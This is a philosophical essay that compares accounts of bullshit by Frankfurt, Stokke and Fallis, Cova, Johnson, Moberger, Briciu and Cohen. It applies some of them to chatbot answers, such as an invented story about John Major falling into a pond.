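Suppose a dinner guest announces what Cleopatra was thinking in the last minute of her life. Nobody could check this. The guest may care whether it is true, in the sense that she would be delighted to have guessed right. But she knows that her evidence neither supports the claim nor counts against it, so she cannot be making it for either reason. On the 2017 definition, she is bullshitting. A historian who says that Cleopatra may have been thinking of her children is in a different position, because she claims only that this is possible, and her evidence supports that. Cova credits Stokke and Fallis with bringing such "irretrievably speculative" comments into the debate.

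The same analysis applies to claims that somebody could check. In an example of Stokke's that Briciu retells, Lisa and her friends are looking forward to a fishing trip. Lisa has no idea what the fishing is like at the lake, but she gets carried away and tells them that it is outstanding. It is awkward to call her indifferent to truth, because she wants the claim to be true. She is still bullshitting on this definition, because she did not stop to ask what her evidence suggested. Someone who believes a false medical theory and repeats it in an honest effort to inform people is not bullshitting, a result that Stokke and Fallis accept.

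### Implications, presuppositions and questions

Assertion is only one way of adding something to the common ground. Whitcomb points out in *Bullshit Questions* that the analysis therefore also covers what people imply, as Bea does when she hints that Smith has a girlfriend, and what they presuppose. A question can add something by presupposing it. During an idle debate about whether the queen stole the tarts, a joker asks why the tarts weren't stolen after all, which presupposes that nobody stole them.

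Whitcomb thinks that some questions are bullshit because of the asker's attitude to the answers he may get, and that the 2017 definition misses them because it applies only to someone who is supplying an answer. A jaded lawyer, for example, asks every new client whether he is innocent, but long ago stopped caring whether the reply is true. A student asks whether Descartes was a sceptic, intending to repeat the reply in an exam, and would not mind learning that it was wrong. Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025), in *Is this a bullshit question?*, likewise object that Stokke and Fallis rely on questions throughout without considering that a question might itself be bullshit. This is a fair objection to the 2017 definition, but Stokke took up the matter in his book the following year. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book treats asking without interest in the answer as a kind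 of bullshitting, since such a question adds nothing useful to the common inquiry.

Robinson and his co-authors open with a different sort of case, from the film *My Cousin Vinny*. A prosecutor tests an expert witness by asking for the correct ignition timing on a 1955 Chevrolet with a 327 engine. She calls it a bullshit question, because Chevrolet did not make that engine in 1955. In the terms of the model, the prosecutor's question divides up a set of possibilities that excludes the actual world, so anyone who answers with a number helps make the car's existence part of the common ground. Fisher's request that ChatGPT describe John Major's fall into a pond has the same structure, if Major never fell into one.

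### Liars who are steering an inquiry

Louise is a hard case for the third condition. She tells Tom that it always rains in Chicago at this time of year so that he will buy an umbrella. She believes her claim is false, but unlike the children who misdirect the stranger, she has no wish for it to be false and would be relieved to find that it was true.

Stokke and Fallis deal with her by separating two things that "Louise wants to answer the question with something she believes to be false" could mean. It could mean that she wants Tom to end up with a false answer, whichever one it is. That is true of the children and not of Louise. Or it could mean that there is a particular answer that she wants Tom to accept, and that she happens to believe it false. That is true of Louise. She has started a small inquiry into the weather in Chicago and is steering it to a conclusion of her choosing. The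 same goes for Jerry, who invents a dinner with his mother to avoid dinner at Ben's. The orator who tells the cherry-tree story is not steering any inquiry about George Washington, and another patriotic story would have served her just as well. In 2017, then, Stokke and Fallis held that Louise and Jerry lie without bullshitting, whereas the orator does both. (Cova writes that on their account no lie can be bullshit, but the orator shows that this is a mistake.)

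Louise does differ from the orator, but the definition captures the difference only on a lenient reading of its third condition. That condition concerns what the speaker's evidence suggests, and Louise does not care what hers suggests. If it changed overnight and favoured rain, she would tell Tom the same thing in the morning. She wants Tom to accept *this* answer. The lenient reading clears her by treating it as enough that she wants a particular answer accepted while believing it false. On a stricter reading, Louise is a bullshitter, and Jerry probably is too. Fallis had defended the view that ordinary liars are bullshitters in his earlier paper.

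### The 2025 test of being guided by the truth

By 2025 Stokke and Fallis were willing to explore a position between these two, on which Louise is both bullshitting and lying, while Jerry is only lying. To distinguish the two speakers, they propose that a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would say *p* for the same reasons whether she believed *p* or its negation. They compare only possible situations much like the actual one, so the test does not depend on what Louise would say if her character were very different.

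The orator fails the test most clearly, since even if she believed the cherry-tree story, her sincerity would be accidental. Louise is also meant to fail, while Jerry is meant to pass, since he would mention a real dinner with his mother because it was real.

A commercial motive alone does not make someone a bullshitter on this test. A shopkeeper who has read the forecast may mention the rain purely to make a sale, but if she would keep quiet when she expected sunshine, her belief affects what she says. The children who misdirect the stranger are also guided by the truth, in a thin sense, because they would not have pointed that way if they had thought the library was there.

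The phrase "for the same reasons" causes trouble because people rarely have only one reason for saying something. When Jerry truthfully tells Ben about dinner with his mother, he is also getting out of an invitation without giving offence, and he has that reason when he lies too. On a literal reading, the test therefore wrongly applies to him. Stokke and Fallis acknowledge in a note that the wording needs refining. The test should depend on whether the speaker's reasons differ between the two situations. Jerry's do, since when he tells the truth he has the additional reason that what he says is true.

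But Louise's may differ in the same way, if she too would have spoken because what she said was true. Stokke and Fallis answer this objection with an imagined rebuke. Even if Louise believed what she said about the rain, someone could tell her that she was just saying it to sell the umbrella. If Jerry really were dining with his mother, it would make no sense to tell him that he was just saying so to escape the invitation. At most, someone could say that he would have lied if he had needed to, which is a reason to distrust him but not to call him a bullshitter.

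The rebuke fits Louise only because we naturally picture her as a seller who will say anything. If she were instead a conscientious shopkeeper who hardly ever lies but is behind with the rent this month, the rebuke would be unfair, because she would have mentioned the rain as a kindness to a customer had she believed in it. Jerry's classification can change as well. Stokke and Fallis grant in another note that he would arguably be bullshitting if his overriding aim were to avoid dinner at Ben's. The two stories as told therefore do not settle which liar is bullshitting. A definition can survive this, because there may be a plain fact about what Louise would have said and why. But the test sorts people by motives that a listener usually cannot see, and it draws no general line between sales talk and social excuses.

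The test also loses some of what the 2017 definition achieved. It does not mention a question, so it does not pick out evasion, and Howard passes it just as Carson's politician did. Lisa passes too, since she would hardly have praised the fishing to her friends if she had believed the lake was empty. Stokke and Fallis offer the test to separate some liars from others, and it would be a poor replacement for their whole earlier account.

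### Three objections from Cova

Cova argues that the 2017 definition wrongly classifies two people as bullshitting and misses a kind of bullshit that everybody recognises. His cases also bear on the 2025 test, which came later.

One of the two people is a student taking an exam about a great philosopher. He has heard that other specialists reject his teacher's interpretation but has not looked into it, because he only wants to pass and never hear of this philosopher again. He writes what the teacher wants. He seems to meet the definition of bullshitting, which Cova finds very strange. Cova anticipates the reply that an exam is not a real inquiry, but he notes that Carson's student, who covers his ignorance with true remarks about related matters, would then not be bullshitting either.

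A better reply is that bullshitting is relative to a question. As Robinson and colleagues observe, a teacher who asks a student something she already knows is inviting him to show what he has learned. The question under discussion in the exam is then, plausibly, what the course taught about this philosopher. Cova's student answers that question with excellent evidence, while Carson's student hands in something else. So the definition can count Carson's student as bullshitting, but not Cova's, without any special rule for exams. If the examiner had really asked the class to judge which interpretation was correct, and Cova's student had repeated the one she preferred, his answer could reasonably be called bullshit.

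The objection therefore fails against the 2017 definition. It has more force against the 2025 test, which counts this student as a bullshitter, like the creationist who writes what his biology teacher expects.

Cova's other supposed false positive is Bob, whose illness gives him very good days and very bad ones. His worried friends keep asking how he is. He is tired of giving serious answers, so he says "fine" every time without thinking. Cova adds that the definition would count everyone who says "fine" automatically as a bullshitter. That part of the objection is weak, because between acquaintances "how are you?" is usually a greeting, and a person who returns a greeting is not contributing an answer to any question.

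Bob's friends, however, really want to know. He answers without caring whether his answer matches his evidence, which is unusually good. He is therefore bullshitting on the 2017 definition, and also on the 2025 test, since he would say "fine" to end the conversation whether he believed it or not. Here Cova's objection succeeds, at least for anyone who shares his sense that "bullshitting" is the wrong word for a sick man protecting his privacy. A defender could accept that Bob is bullshitting and add that bullshitting is sometimes harmless and even justified. That position is tolerable, but it applies the word to cases very different from Frankfurt's orator.

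The proposed counterexample to the definition is a restaurant menu. The comedian Sebastian Marx, who once worked as a waiter in France, jokes about a dish called "tasty fisherman's hodgepodge on a bed of finely crushed puree". It was fish and potatoes, and he calls the name bullshit. But the menu's writer was answering the question of what there was to eat, and he would never have given that name to venison with green vegetables. He cared that his evidence supported what he wrote, and he would not have written it if he had believed it false, so neither the definition nor the test counts him as a bullshitter.

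One reply is that the writer bullshits by implication, because he suggests that the dish is special without caring whether it is. Here too, Cova doubts that there is a definite claim behind the general impression. A stronger reply is that Stokke and Fallis define the activity of bullshitting, while Marx was making fun of a product, the dish's name. The name may be bullshit even though its writer wasn't bullshitting. Cova, who defines bullshit by a gap between what a claim promises and what it delivers, would not infer that a writer was bullshitting from the fact that the text is bullshit, or the reverse.

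He has a second example that blocks this reply. A student who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet writes on her CV that she was "responsible for data management, integration and integrity" at a professor's laboratory. It would be odd to deny that she is bullshitting. Yet she is answering an employer's question about her experience, and she has made sure that every word is defensible. If she is also suggesting that she held a senior post, she knows that she did not and wants the employer to believe it anyway, so under the 2017 definition she is, like Louise, merely misleading. The 2025 test might count her as a bullshitter if she would have inflated a senior post for exactly the same reasons, but that depends on her motives, as it did with Louise. The objection that careful, inflated truths can be bullshit therefore succeeds against the 2017 definition, and the 2025 test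 may not answer it.

### What the definitions presuppose in a producer

Neither version requires the producer to hide anything, so both ask less of a machine than Frankfurt's account in that respect. They ask for other things instead:

- *Evidence.* The 2017 definition refers to what the speaker's own evidence suggests about an answer. A language model that has just run a search has retrieved documents that could play this part. One that answers immediately has only the prompt and whatever training left in its settings.
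- *Concern.* Taken literally, the second and third conditions only require that two concerns be absent, and a teapot lacks both. The work of excluding teapots then falls to the first condition. Whitcomb glosses it as *trying* to add something to the common ground, which brings an aim back in.
- *Belief.* A producer without beliefs gives the 2025 test nothing to compare, unless someone finds a substitute for belief.
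- *Reasons for speaking.* The test also asks whether those reasons would stay the same. Louise's wish to sell an umbrella is a reason for her to mention the rain. Whatever made "garden party" a probable continuation of the story about John Major is a cause of what ChatGPT wrote, and it takes a further argument to show that it was also a reason.

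## Carelessness about evidence as the mark of bullshit

Stokke and Fallis's definition does not count people who sincerely repeat a false medical theory as bullshitters. Yet people who call astrology or the claim that vaccines cause autism bullshit rarely ask whether the speaker is sincere. Three philosophers have taken such cases as a reason to define bullshit by carelessness in looking for the truth, which is possible even for someone who cares a great deal about the truth.

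### Johnson and the culpably confused

Johnson (2010), in *Bullshit Advertising*, describes a student who hands in an extremely confused essay. She wants a good grade and knows she won't get one unless what she writes is true, or could reasonably pass for true, so she is not indifferent to truth. Teachers call such work bullshit if she could have done better by trying harder. If they find out that it is the best she can do, they withdraw the word. Johnson calls this "culpably confused bullshit", and he thinks sincere campaigners for teaching Intelligent Design as a rival to evolutionary theory produce it too. On his definition, a person is bullshitting if and only if:

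1. she asserts something, openly or by implication;
2. when she asserts it, or earlier when she came to accept it, a competing interest overrode or replaced any impartial interest in what is true;
3. nothing excuses this;
4. if she asserts it openly, she does not believe it to be false.

The second condition concerns how the speaker formed her belief. A campaigner may honestly report her view of evolution, but if she holds it because it suits her religion, she went wrong in forming it. The interest behind the belief must also compete with the truth, so a scientist is not bullshitting just because she wants a Nobel Prize.

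Johnson's definition therefore still depends on motives, which makes it hard to apply to people who are careless for no particular reason. An amateur historian may misdate a battle because he never checks anything. If his wish for an easy life counts as a competing interest, nearly all carelessness meets the condition, but if it doesn't, the definition does not cover him.

### Moberger's sincere astrologer

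In *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy*, Moberger (2020) distinguishes caring whether one's statements are true from taking care that they are. Some astrologers are charlatans, but others believe what they tell their clients. Moberger thinks astrology would be bullshit even if all of them believed it, because the believers lack what he calls epistemic conscientiousness. They may care about evidence, but they collect anecdotes that suit them and ignore the rest.

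Almost everyone is careless about evidence sometimes, so Moberger requires a minimum degree of carelessness. He does not think anyone can state the degree precisely, and suggests looking for systematic use of familiar fallacies, such as cherry-picking and attacking a caricature of an opponent's view. He adds in a note that people may reserve the verb "bullshitting" for speakers who are indifferent to truth. On that usage, a sincere astrologer could produce bullshit without bullshitting.

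Moberger's account is still process-based, because he holds that whether a claim is bullshit depends on how people come to accept and communicate it. The belief that the Earth is flat is bullshit today, but it was presumably reasonable for prehistoric people. Cova objects that a scientist might think about a philosophical problem without knowing any of the literature and still produce insightful arguments. Moberger treats ignorance of the relevant distinctions as a sign of carelessness, yet calling these arguments bullshit would be strange. Moberger could reply that someone who argues well has shown enough care, even if she hasn't read the literature. He has no similar reply about the French restaurant menu, whose writer probably asked the chef what he was cooking and had the staff check the wording.

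### Briciu's argument

Briciu goes furthest in removing the speaker's attitude from the definition. His argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. A person can care whether a claim is true and still be bullshitting.
2. What is wrong in such cases is how the person treats the evidence.
3. Anyone who is indifferent to the truth of a claim is also indifferent to the evidence for it, but not the other way round.
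4. Some bullshitters are not indifferent to the evidence either.
5. What they have in common with the others is carelessness, which is not an attitude.
6. Anyone who is indifferent to the evidence is also careless with it, but not the other way round.
7. Therefore, a speaker is bullshitting if and only if he communicates something, by stating or implying it, and is careless toward the evidence for it.

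Briciu supports the first two premises with the examples of Lisa, who wants the fishing to be good, and of people who trust their gut over expert consensus, as Donald Trump said in a 2018 interview that he sometimes did. He supports the fourth with the example of a mother who does her own research on the internet instead of asking a doctor, decides against vaccinating her child, and tells people that vaccines cause autism. She has looked for evidence and cares about it, but she knows too little about medicine to tell what good evidence would be.

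The fifth premise comes from a 1961 article by Alan White, who distinguished not caring *about* something, which is indifference, from not taking care *of* it, which is carelessness. Someone may care very much about not passing on a deadly virus and still forget to take precautions. We have to mention an attitude to explain indifference, but only something the person left undone to explain carelessness.

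The premises that connect indifference with carelessness are weaker. A bored laboratory technician may be indifferent to what her samples show but still handle the evidence carefully, following every step of the protocol because her supervisor checks. Frankfurt's orator could likewise say that George Washington was the first president only to look patriotic, even though he has excellent evidence for the claim. Briciu presents Frankfurt's definition as a special case of his own, but some speakers who are indifferent to truth do not meet Briciu's definition.

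Another of Briciu's examples, taken from the philosopher Michael Wreen, is a man who spends years devising a system for beating casinos and sincerely recommends it in lectures, although it is full of silly errors. If the man checked everything he knew how to check, he seems incompetent rather than careless. Briciu can call him careless only by a standard that the man does not grasp.

Briciu takes the standard of adequate evidence from Grice, who held that people in a conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, including not saying things for which they lack adequate evidence. The linguist Marta Dynel lets the speaker decide what is adequate. Briciu replies that the maxim would then forbid only a kind of insincerity, whereas listeners expect speakers to be reliable as well as sincere. He thinks the subject and purpose of the conversation determine how much evidence is enough.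 A report in a reliable newspaper is enough for recounting a squabble between two parties, but judging a scientific hypothesis requires meeting the standards of the field.

### Whether carelessness needs an agent

When a plumber leaves a joint loose because he did not test it, calling his repair careless means both that the joint is loose and that somebody ought to have tested it. The customer can find the loose joint without knowing what the plumber was thinking, but that alone does not show carelessness, because frost can loosen a joint in the same way and nobody calls frost careless. Briciu's own explanation of the word includes this "ought", since he describes carelessness as failing to take care of things that one should take care of.

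The legal idea of negligence shows that a standard of carelessness need not depend much on a person's state of mind. *The Wrong of Bullshit* uses the example of a roofer who throws building material into a busy street without looking down. Whether she is ignorant, lazy, unimaginative or even eager to hurt someone, she is negligent because a reasonable person would have looked. This duty does not depend on having a special role. Suppose a guest at a departmental potluck has no idea whether a dish contains peanut oil but says that it does not, and a colleague ends up in hospital. The guest was negligent too, although he was not there as a cook or a doctor.

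The roofer could have looked down, and the guest could have said he did not know. A sentry who falls asleep has no attitude to the enemy while he sleeps, but he is careless because he could and should have stayed awake. A scarecrow in the same field is not careless, because it could not have kept watch. So Briciu's argument removes the need for a particular attitude at the moment of speaking, but not the need for an agent.

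Johnson and Moberger make this requirement explicit. Johnson excuses a person whose mental illness makes him rave, even if what he says is nonsense, because he is incapable of concern for truth. Johnson also excuses a five-year-old who repeats her parents' "bullshit beliefs" to her kindergarten class. Moberger says that a bullshitter must be able to respond to reasons and argument, which someone in acute psychosis temporarily cannot do.

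Briciu has no such clause, so his view of the five-year-old depends on how we read him. She is bullshitting if it is enough that she lacks adequate evidence that vaccines cause autism, but not if "careless" implies that she could have done better. The philosopher Scott Kimbrough, whom Johnson criticises, is willing to call blameless people bullshitters, just as we call someone who kills blamelessly a killer. Briciu could follow him, but he would then be defining bullshitting as speaking without adequate evidence, and the word "careless" would add nothing. He does not seem to want this, since he says that honest believers are at fault for failing to check their claims.

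### The two television viewers

Cova tests these accounts by imagining a man named John in two cases. In one, John hears in a television documentary that homeopathy can cure cancer. In the other, he hears that homeopathy does not work. John generally trusts documentaries, so in both cases he believes the claim and repeats it in conversation without checking it. He takes the same care each time, yet only the claim about curing cancer seems to be bullshit. If his carelessness made it bullshit, the true claim would be bullshit too. Cova thinks this would make the concept useless, because most people pass on most of what they know in the same way.

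Johnson can reply that John is not bullshitting in either case, since trusting documentaries is not an interest that competes with the truth. The claim about cancer can still be bullshit because of the people who started it, like the beliefs the five-year-old got from her parents. This fits ordinary speech quite well. But this reply requires that somebody earlier was culpable, and a false medical idea may have started with an honest doctor who did his best with the knowledge of his time.

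Moberger can point to the people who now defend each claim. Homeopaths, unlike the researchers who ran the trials, explain away the results that go against homeopathy. John's own lapse may be too small to count in either case. But Moberger also has to accept that a true claim can be bullshit, and he does. He writes that a self-help book argued from cherry-picked anecdotes is pseudoscience even if its conclusions match those of established psychology. He would say the same of John's true claim if John belonged to a sect that dogmatically rejected homeopathy.

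Briciu does not discuss the case, but his view that context settles what counts as adequate evidence suggests a reply. Driving at a certain speed may be careless on ice but not on a dry road. Similarly, a documentary may be adequate evidence for a claim that agrees with what doctors generally say, but far from adequate for one that contradicts it. On this view, John should have checked before telling anyone that homeopathy cures cancer.

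This reply works only because that claim is so surprising. Suppose instead that two documentaries about obscure food supplements sound equally plausible, but only one is reliable. Briciu could say that John has adequate evidence only when he watches the reliable one, because adequacy depends on the source and not on John's opinion of it. But John was no more careless when he watched the unreliable one. He was unlucky in his choice of programme. Briciu treats carelessness toward the evidence and lack of adequate evidence as the same fault, but in this example John lacks adequate evidence without being any more careless.

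Cova also objects that nobody could recognise bullshit defined in this way, since we cannot tell whether a person's belief in evolution comes from careful study or from a documentary. This objection is weaker, because we often cannot recognise lies from the words alone either, and that is no reason to define lying differently.

### A model that could have looked

Suppose a user asks a language model with a working search tool Fisher's question about John Major, and the model produces the garden party story without searching. Johnson's definition applies only if some interest competed with the truth. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, point out that truthfulness is only one measure of a model's performance, alongside others such as helpfulness, profitability and customer adoption. The company has an interest in profit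 and may well have put it ahead of truth, but it was the model, not the company, that asserted that Major fell into a pond.

On Moberger's account, a model's answer can be unconscientious only if the model can respond to reasons. Models often withdraw a claim when a user pastes in a document that contradicts it. Someone who counts this as responding to reasons can call the answer unconscientious, but someone who thinks it only resembles responding to reasons has to excuse the model, as Moberger excuses the person in psychosis.

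Briciu's definition is the easiest to apply, because "could have checked" has a plain meaning when a model has a search tool. Whether the model could have checked is close to Fisher's question of whether the producer assessed its answer for truth. Even a model without the tool could have produced a more careful answer by hedging with a word like "apparently" or "reportedly", which Briciu notes listeners expect from speakers with weak evidence. This leaves open who *ought* to have checked.

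Legal scholars have mostly given that duty to people. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose holding AI programs to objective standards of conduct, which in practice means holding the people and companies behind them to those standards. They compare a model that makes up crimes by a real person to a defectively designed product rather than a negligent journalist, partly because journalists research a topic before publishing and models "do not work this way". That reason is out of date, since many models now search before they answer. Their other reason, that only human beings can bear responsibility, holds whether or not models search. Wachter and colleagues likewise call plausible but subtly inaccurate model output "careless speech", and argue for a legal duty on the companies that provide the models. In both proposals, output counts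 as careless because of the people or companies that made or supplied the model.

To apply Briciu's definition, we must also say what evidence was available to the model. The training data is the most abundant candidate, but a model normally has only what training left in its parameters, much as a person may remember a fact but forget where she read it. Wachter and colleagues add that nobody consistently checks the data for truth, and that it includes jokes and fiction as well as reports. What a model retains may therefore be adequate evidence about the capital of France, on which many sources agree, but not about a minor accident in 1992.

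The prompt is available in a more literal sense, since the model processes it to produce the answer. If a user pastes in a newspaper article and the model misreports it, the answer does not fit evidence the model had. Fisher's prompt contained only her presupposition that Major had fallen into a pond. Treating that as testimony would be a poor way to answer someone asking what happened.

Search results most resemble the evidence a person consults, because they are documents that the model can quote and a reader can inspect. But retrieving them is not enough, since Wachter and colleagues report that early systems that linked to sources often misinterpreted them. Finding nothing can also be evidence. In the story, photographers captured the moment, so the lack of any report after a thorough search of the newspapers would count heavily against it.

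In the case of the unused tool, nobody had retrieved any results. Stokke and Fallis's definition concerns the evidence a speaker has, so it does not fault the model for missing those results. On Briciu's definition, a speaker can be at fault for not obtaining evidence. How much a model should search would depend on the question, as it does for people. A librarian need not look up the capital of France, but she should look up an incident she has never heard of if it takes her a few seconds. If a chatbot's operator has switched search off to save money, the model could not have looked, and the operator decided to do without the evidence.

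## Cohen: text that cannot be made clear

Cohen judges a text without asking how anyone came to write it, so he avoids the question of whether a model was careless, which depends on what it could have checked and who should have made it check. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, had academic texts in mind. In the 1960s he had been attracted to the school of Louis Althusser, a French Marxist known for difficult prose. Lewis, in *Is There Less Bullshit in For Marx than in Reading Capital?*, retells an incident that helped to change Cohen's standards. Cohen had said that, in Marx's view, a rich capitalist's mistress loves the money itself, rather than loving him because of his money. An American philosopher asked him exactly what this meant and how anyone could tell whether it was true. Cohen later wrote that the rebuke hit him hard, and that he stopped writing like a poet who puts down what sounds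 good and need not defend it.

### The honest disciple and the lucky speaker

Cohen argues that indifference to truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for every kind of bullshit. It is not necessary because the honest reader who repeats an empty sentence in good faith cares about the truth. To show that it is not sufficient, Cohen imagines a speaker who does not care whether what he says is true but happens to say something true. Frankfurt would still call the statement bullshit, but Cohen thinks it could not be bullshit in at least one sense of the word.

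The example of the lucky speaker shows only that indifference is not sufficient for the kind of bullshit that consists of nonsense, which is the kind Cohen goes on to define. A true statement cannot be nonsense, because nonsense makes no claim that could be true. But Cohen also allows that a claim nobody could ever check may be bullshit, and such a claim might be true.

Cohen also points to how people answer the accusation. Someone who wants to clear Hegel of bullshitting tries to show that what he wrote makes sense, not that he cared about the truth, which his critics never doubted. This is good evidence that people sometimes use the word for a defect of the text, but not that they always do, because someone defending a politician might well begin by showing that she had checked her figures. (Dublin Review of Books' *When is bullshit real bullshit?* (2026) reports that Cohen considered the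 works of Hegel and Heidegger bullshit, but he wrote that he did not think Hegel was a bullshitter and knew too little of Heidegger to judge.)

### What makes a text unclarifiable

Bullshit in Cohen's sense is obscure text that nobody can make clear. Anything that seems to clarify it is not recognisable as a version of the original. Difficulty alone therefore does not make a text bullshit. A page of quantum mechanics is obscure to most people, but a physicist can explain it, and other physicists will agree that her explanation matches the page.

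Cohen calls this defect **unclarifiable unclarity** and distinguishes three forms of it, though he allows that there are probably more. First, a sentence may itself be unclear. Second, its meaning may be clear but its point unclear, as a reader might find with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand him. Third, it may be unclear why one statement should support another. In "Rents have doubled since 2010, which is why Plato distrusted poets", a reader can easily understand each half but not the connection between them.

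Lewis treats unclear support as a kind of unclear point, since both concern how a sentence relates to what surrounds it. It still deserves separate mention, because a text can be bullshit in this way even if every sentence in it is clear and has an obvious purpose.

Cohen refuses to define "clear" and doubts that anyone could give an illuminating definition. He accepts that people with different background beliefs will apply different standards of clarity and so disagree about which texts are bullshit. He doesn't consider this an objection to the criterion, since some of those people may be wrong.

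### The negation test

Cohen offers a test instead of a definition, and credits it to Arthur J. Brown. The test is to add the word "not" to a text, or remove it if it is already there. If the changed text is exactly as plausible as the original, the text is unclear, because someone who would react the same way to a statement and its denial has not grasped any force in the statement. Cohen expects the test to catch the physicist Alan Sokal's 1996 hoax article, a deliberately absurd essay on quantum gravity that the journal *Social Text* published as serious work.

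Cohen says that failing the test is sufficient for unclarity but not necessary. In his lion example, "If a lion could speak, we would understand him" is a different claim from Wittgenstein's, and many people will find one more plausible than the other. Wittgenstein's remark therefore passes, although its point may remain obscure. A sentence can also pass because of its tone. "Wisdom opens the soul to the light of being" sounds more plausible than its negation to anyone who associates wisdom with light, even if they have no idea what either sentence claims.

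It is less obvious that a text that fails the test must be unclear. The claim that the number of trees in Norway is even is as plausible as its negation, yet it is clear. Cohen's reason for the test suggests how to fix it. We do not react the same way to the two claims, because we know that one of them must be false and that a complete count would settle which. So it is better to ask what would be different if the negation were true, and to call the text unclear if nobody can say.

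Even the repaired test detects only unclarity, whereas Cohen's criterion requires unclarity that nobody can remove. Burdge states the missing step in *Meaning in Gibberish*, which says that a text is bullshit if no clarification would make it more or less plausible than its negation. Burdge also complains, fairly, that "plausible" is an unclear word, but the repaired test does not use it.

Cohen's example is a sentence by Étienne Balibar, a philosopher who worked with Althusser. Balibar writes that "dialectic" can first of all mean a form of explanation specially "adapted to the determinant intervention of class struggle in the very fabric of history". Cohen says that this sounds pretty good if you read it quickly, and that the remedy is to read it more slowly. He calls it a wonderful paradigm of bullshit, but adds that he knows Balibar is an honest thinker.

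Suppose we negate the sentence, so that dialectic is *not* a form of explanation specifically adapted to class struggle. A reader who has never studied Marx may find this just as plausible as the original, but that might only reflect her ignorance, as with the trees. A reader who knows that Marx explained history by class struggle will find the original more plausible. She can also say what would be different if the negation were true, which is that dialectical explanations would be no better suited to class struggle than to, say, the weather.

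In his 2002 reply, Frankfurt paraphrased Balibar's sentence as saying that dialectical explanations are supposed to be especially helpful in showing how class struggle has determined the course of history. The paraphrase is clear enough and recognisably what Balibar said. Cohen could object that it omits what "determinant intervention" and "the very fabric" were meant to add. But those phrases may have added nothing, in which case the sentence is inflated but can be made clear. Cohen's paradigm is therefore probably not bullshit by his own criterion. Lewis also thinks that Cohen bungled this example.

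### Poems and kōans

Good poetry is a problem for the criterion, because a good poem may be impossible to clarify. Cohen therefore adds that an unclarifiable text is bullshit only if it also lacks **suggestiveness**, the power to stimulate thought and to reward readers who accept that it has no single meaning. He does not exempt poems on the grounds that they do not claim to contribute to knowledge, because the same words would then be bullshit or not depending on how their author meant them, and he wants a sense of "bullshit" that does not depend on intentions.

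Burdge tests this condition with kōans, short stories that teachers in the Chinese Buddhist school of Chan (in Japan, Zen) have used since the eleventh century to help students progress. In one collection, a student asks several times what Buddha is. The answers include "the very mind is Buddha" and "mind is not Buddha", and nothing in the collection suggests that the two conflict. Since one negates the other and the tradition accepts both, these kōans clearly fail Cohen's test. In another, the teacher answers the same question with "Three pounds of flax!"

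Burdge concludes that many kōans are bullshit in Cohen's sense but still valuable. On Burdge's reading, they frustrate the student to loosen an attachment to language. When a student called Yang Shan asks an abbot to clarify some grand words about a "great mystery", the abbot kicks him in the face and offers no other clarification. The answer about flax is the reverse of Wittgenstein's lion, since it makes no sense as an answer but has a point that we can explain.

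A follower of Cohen would reply that kōans are suggestive and therefore not bullshit. Burdge answers that Sokal's hoax was suggestive in the same way, since it too used nonsense to make a point about philosophy, yet Cohen readily called it bullshit. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because what people learned from the hoax came from a journal's acceptance of the article. Nobody learned anything by pondering what its sentences might mean, whereas a student of Chan may spend months pondering a kōan.

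One could test whether the words themselves have value by changing them. A good poem is rarely still good after its nouns are replaced with others of the same sort. Burdge, however, follows a commentary that treats the sound of the flax answer as central, and adds that the teacher could just as well have struck the table. If so, the value lies in the exchange between teacher and student, and Cohen can call the answer bullshit without calling the exchange worthless. Other kōans may depend more on their wording. In either case, only a suitable reader will find a text suggestive, so the added condition makes the definition depend on the audience, though it still leaves out the author's intentions, as Cohen wanted.

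### What the criterion leaves out

Cohen names two defects besides unclarity that can make a text bullshit. One is argument that is grossly deficient in logic or in sensitivity to evidence, which he calls rubbish. The other is "irretrievably speculative comment". His example, borrowed from the philosopher David Miller, is the claim that everybody thinks about sex far more than people did a century ago. The claim is clear and free of contradiction, but nobody could ever collect the evidence for it. Cohen wrote about such comments fifteen years before Stokke and Fallis built a definition that covers them. He thinks that all these kinds of text lack an appropriate connection to truth, but he does not say what would count as one.

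Cohen's brief remark about rubbish has to cover many cases. Maes and Schaubroeck, in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, observe that pseudoscience is often very specific, as when an astrologer predicts an earthquake on a particular date. Such a prediction is flawed, but not because it is unclear. They suggest that fallacious reasoning and insensitivity to evidence must be central to any analysis of pseudoscience, and admit that this is still vague.

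More awkwardly, Cohen's account leaves out some of the texts he set out to describe. In a passage that Cova quotes, Cohen recalls that some of the Althusserians' theses allowed only two interpretations, one true but uninteresting and the other interesting but obviously false. Cova points out that such theses are clarifiable, since Cohen himself gives two clear interpretations of them. They resemble what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "deepities", statements that seem profound because readers confuse a trivial truth with a striking falsehood.

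Cohen's early remark about the capitalist's mistress may also be a deepity. It could mean that she would leave him if he lost his money, which is a familiar idea, or that she feels for the money what other people feel for a lover, which is surprising and presumably false.

Cohen could reply that the original is still unclarifiable, because its appeal came from suggesting both interpretations at once, and neither alone is recognisable as what it said. But this reply makes the criterion too broad. Many puns and advertising slogans also depend on two meanings, and explaining them does not show that they were nonsense. It seems better to admit that some of the bullshit that bothered Cohen has a meaning, and that the problem is how trivial that meaning is.

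### Frankfurt's reply

Cohen described Frankfurt's kind of bullshit as one of many. Frankfurt did not deny that Cohen's kind exists, but according to the Dublin Review of Books, he considered it much less important and less dangerous than the kind he had analyzed, partly because few people read unintelligible texts.

Frankfurt's more serious objection was that Cohen attacks unclarity without explaining what clarity is. Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025) reports that Frankfurt thought this left Cohen "hoist by [his] own petard". He also asked how much unclarity a text must contain to count as bullshit, and how we can tell a text that is unclarifiable by nature from one so original and complex that scholars need time to explain it.

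The missing definition of clarity is not a great problem, because people recognise a clear explanation without being able to define clarity. Frankfurt also began his essay by warning that any definition of bullshit would be somewhat arbitrary. How much unclarity it takes to make a text bullshit matters more for whole books than for single sentences. Lewis expects that a strict reader applying Cohen's criteria would find some bullshit in Althusser, and suspects that the reader would also find some in Cohen's own work on Marx.

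The possibility of a later explanation is harder to deal with. A critic who calls a text unclarifiable predicts that nobody will ever make it clear, but can only show that the attempts so far have failed. Lewis argues that although Althusser's first formulations may have been hasty, fifty years of commentary have produced clear explanations of his main concepts, and that political scientists, economists and literary critics have used those concepts.

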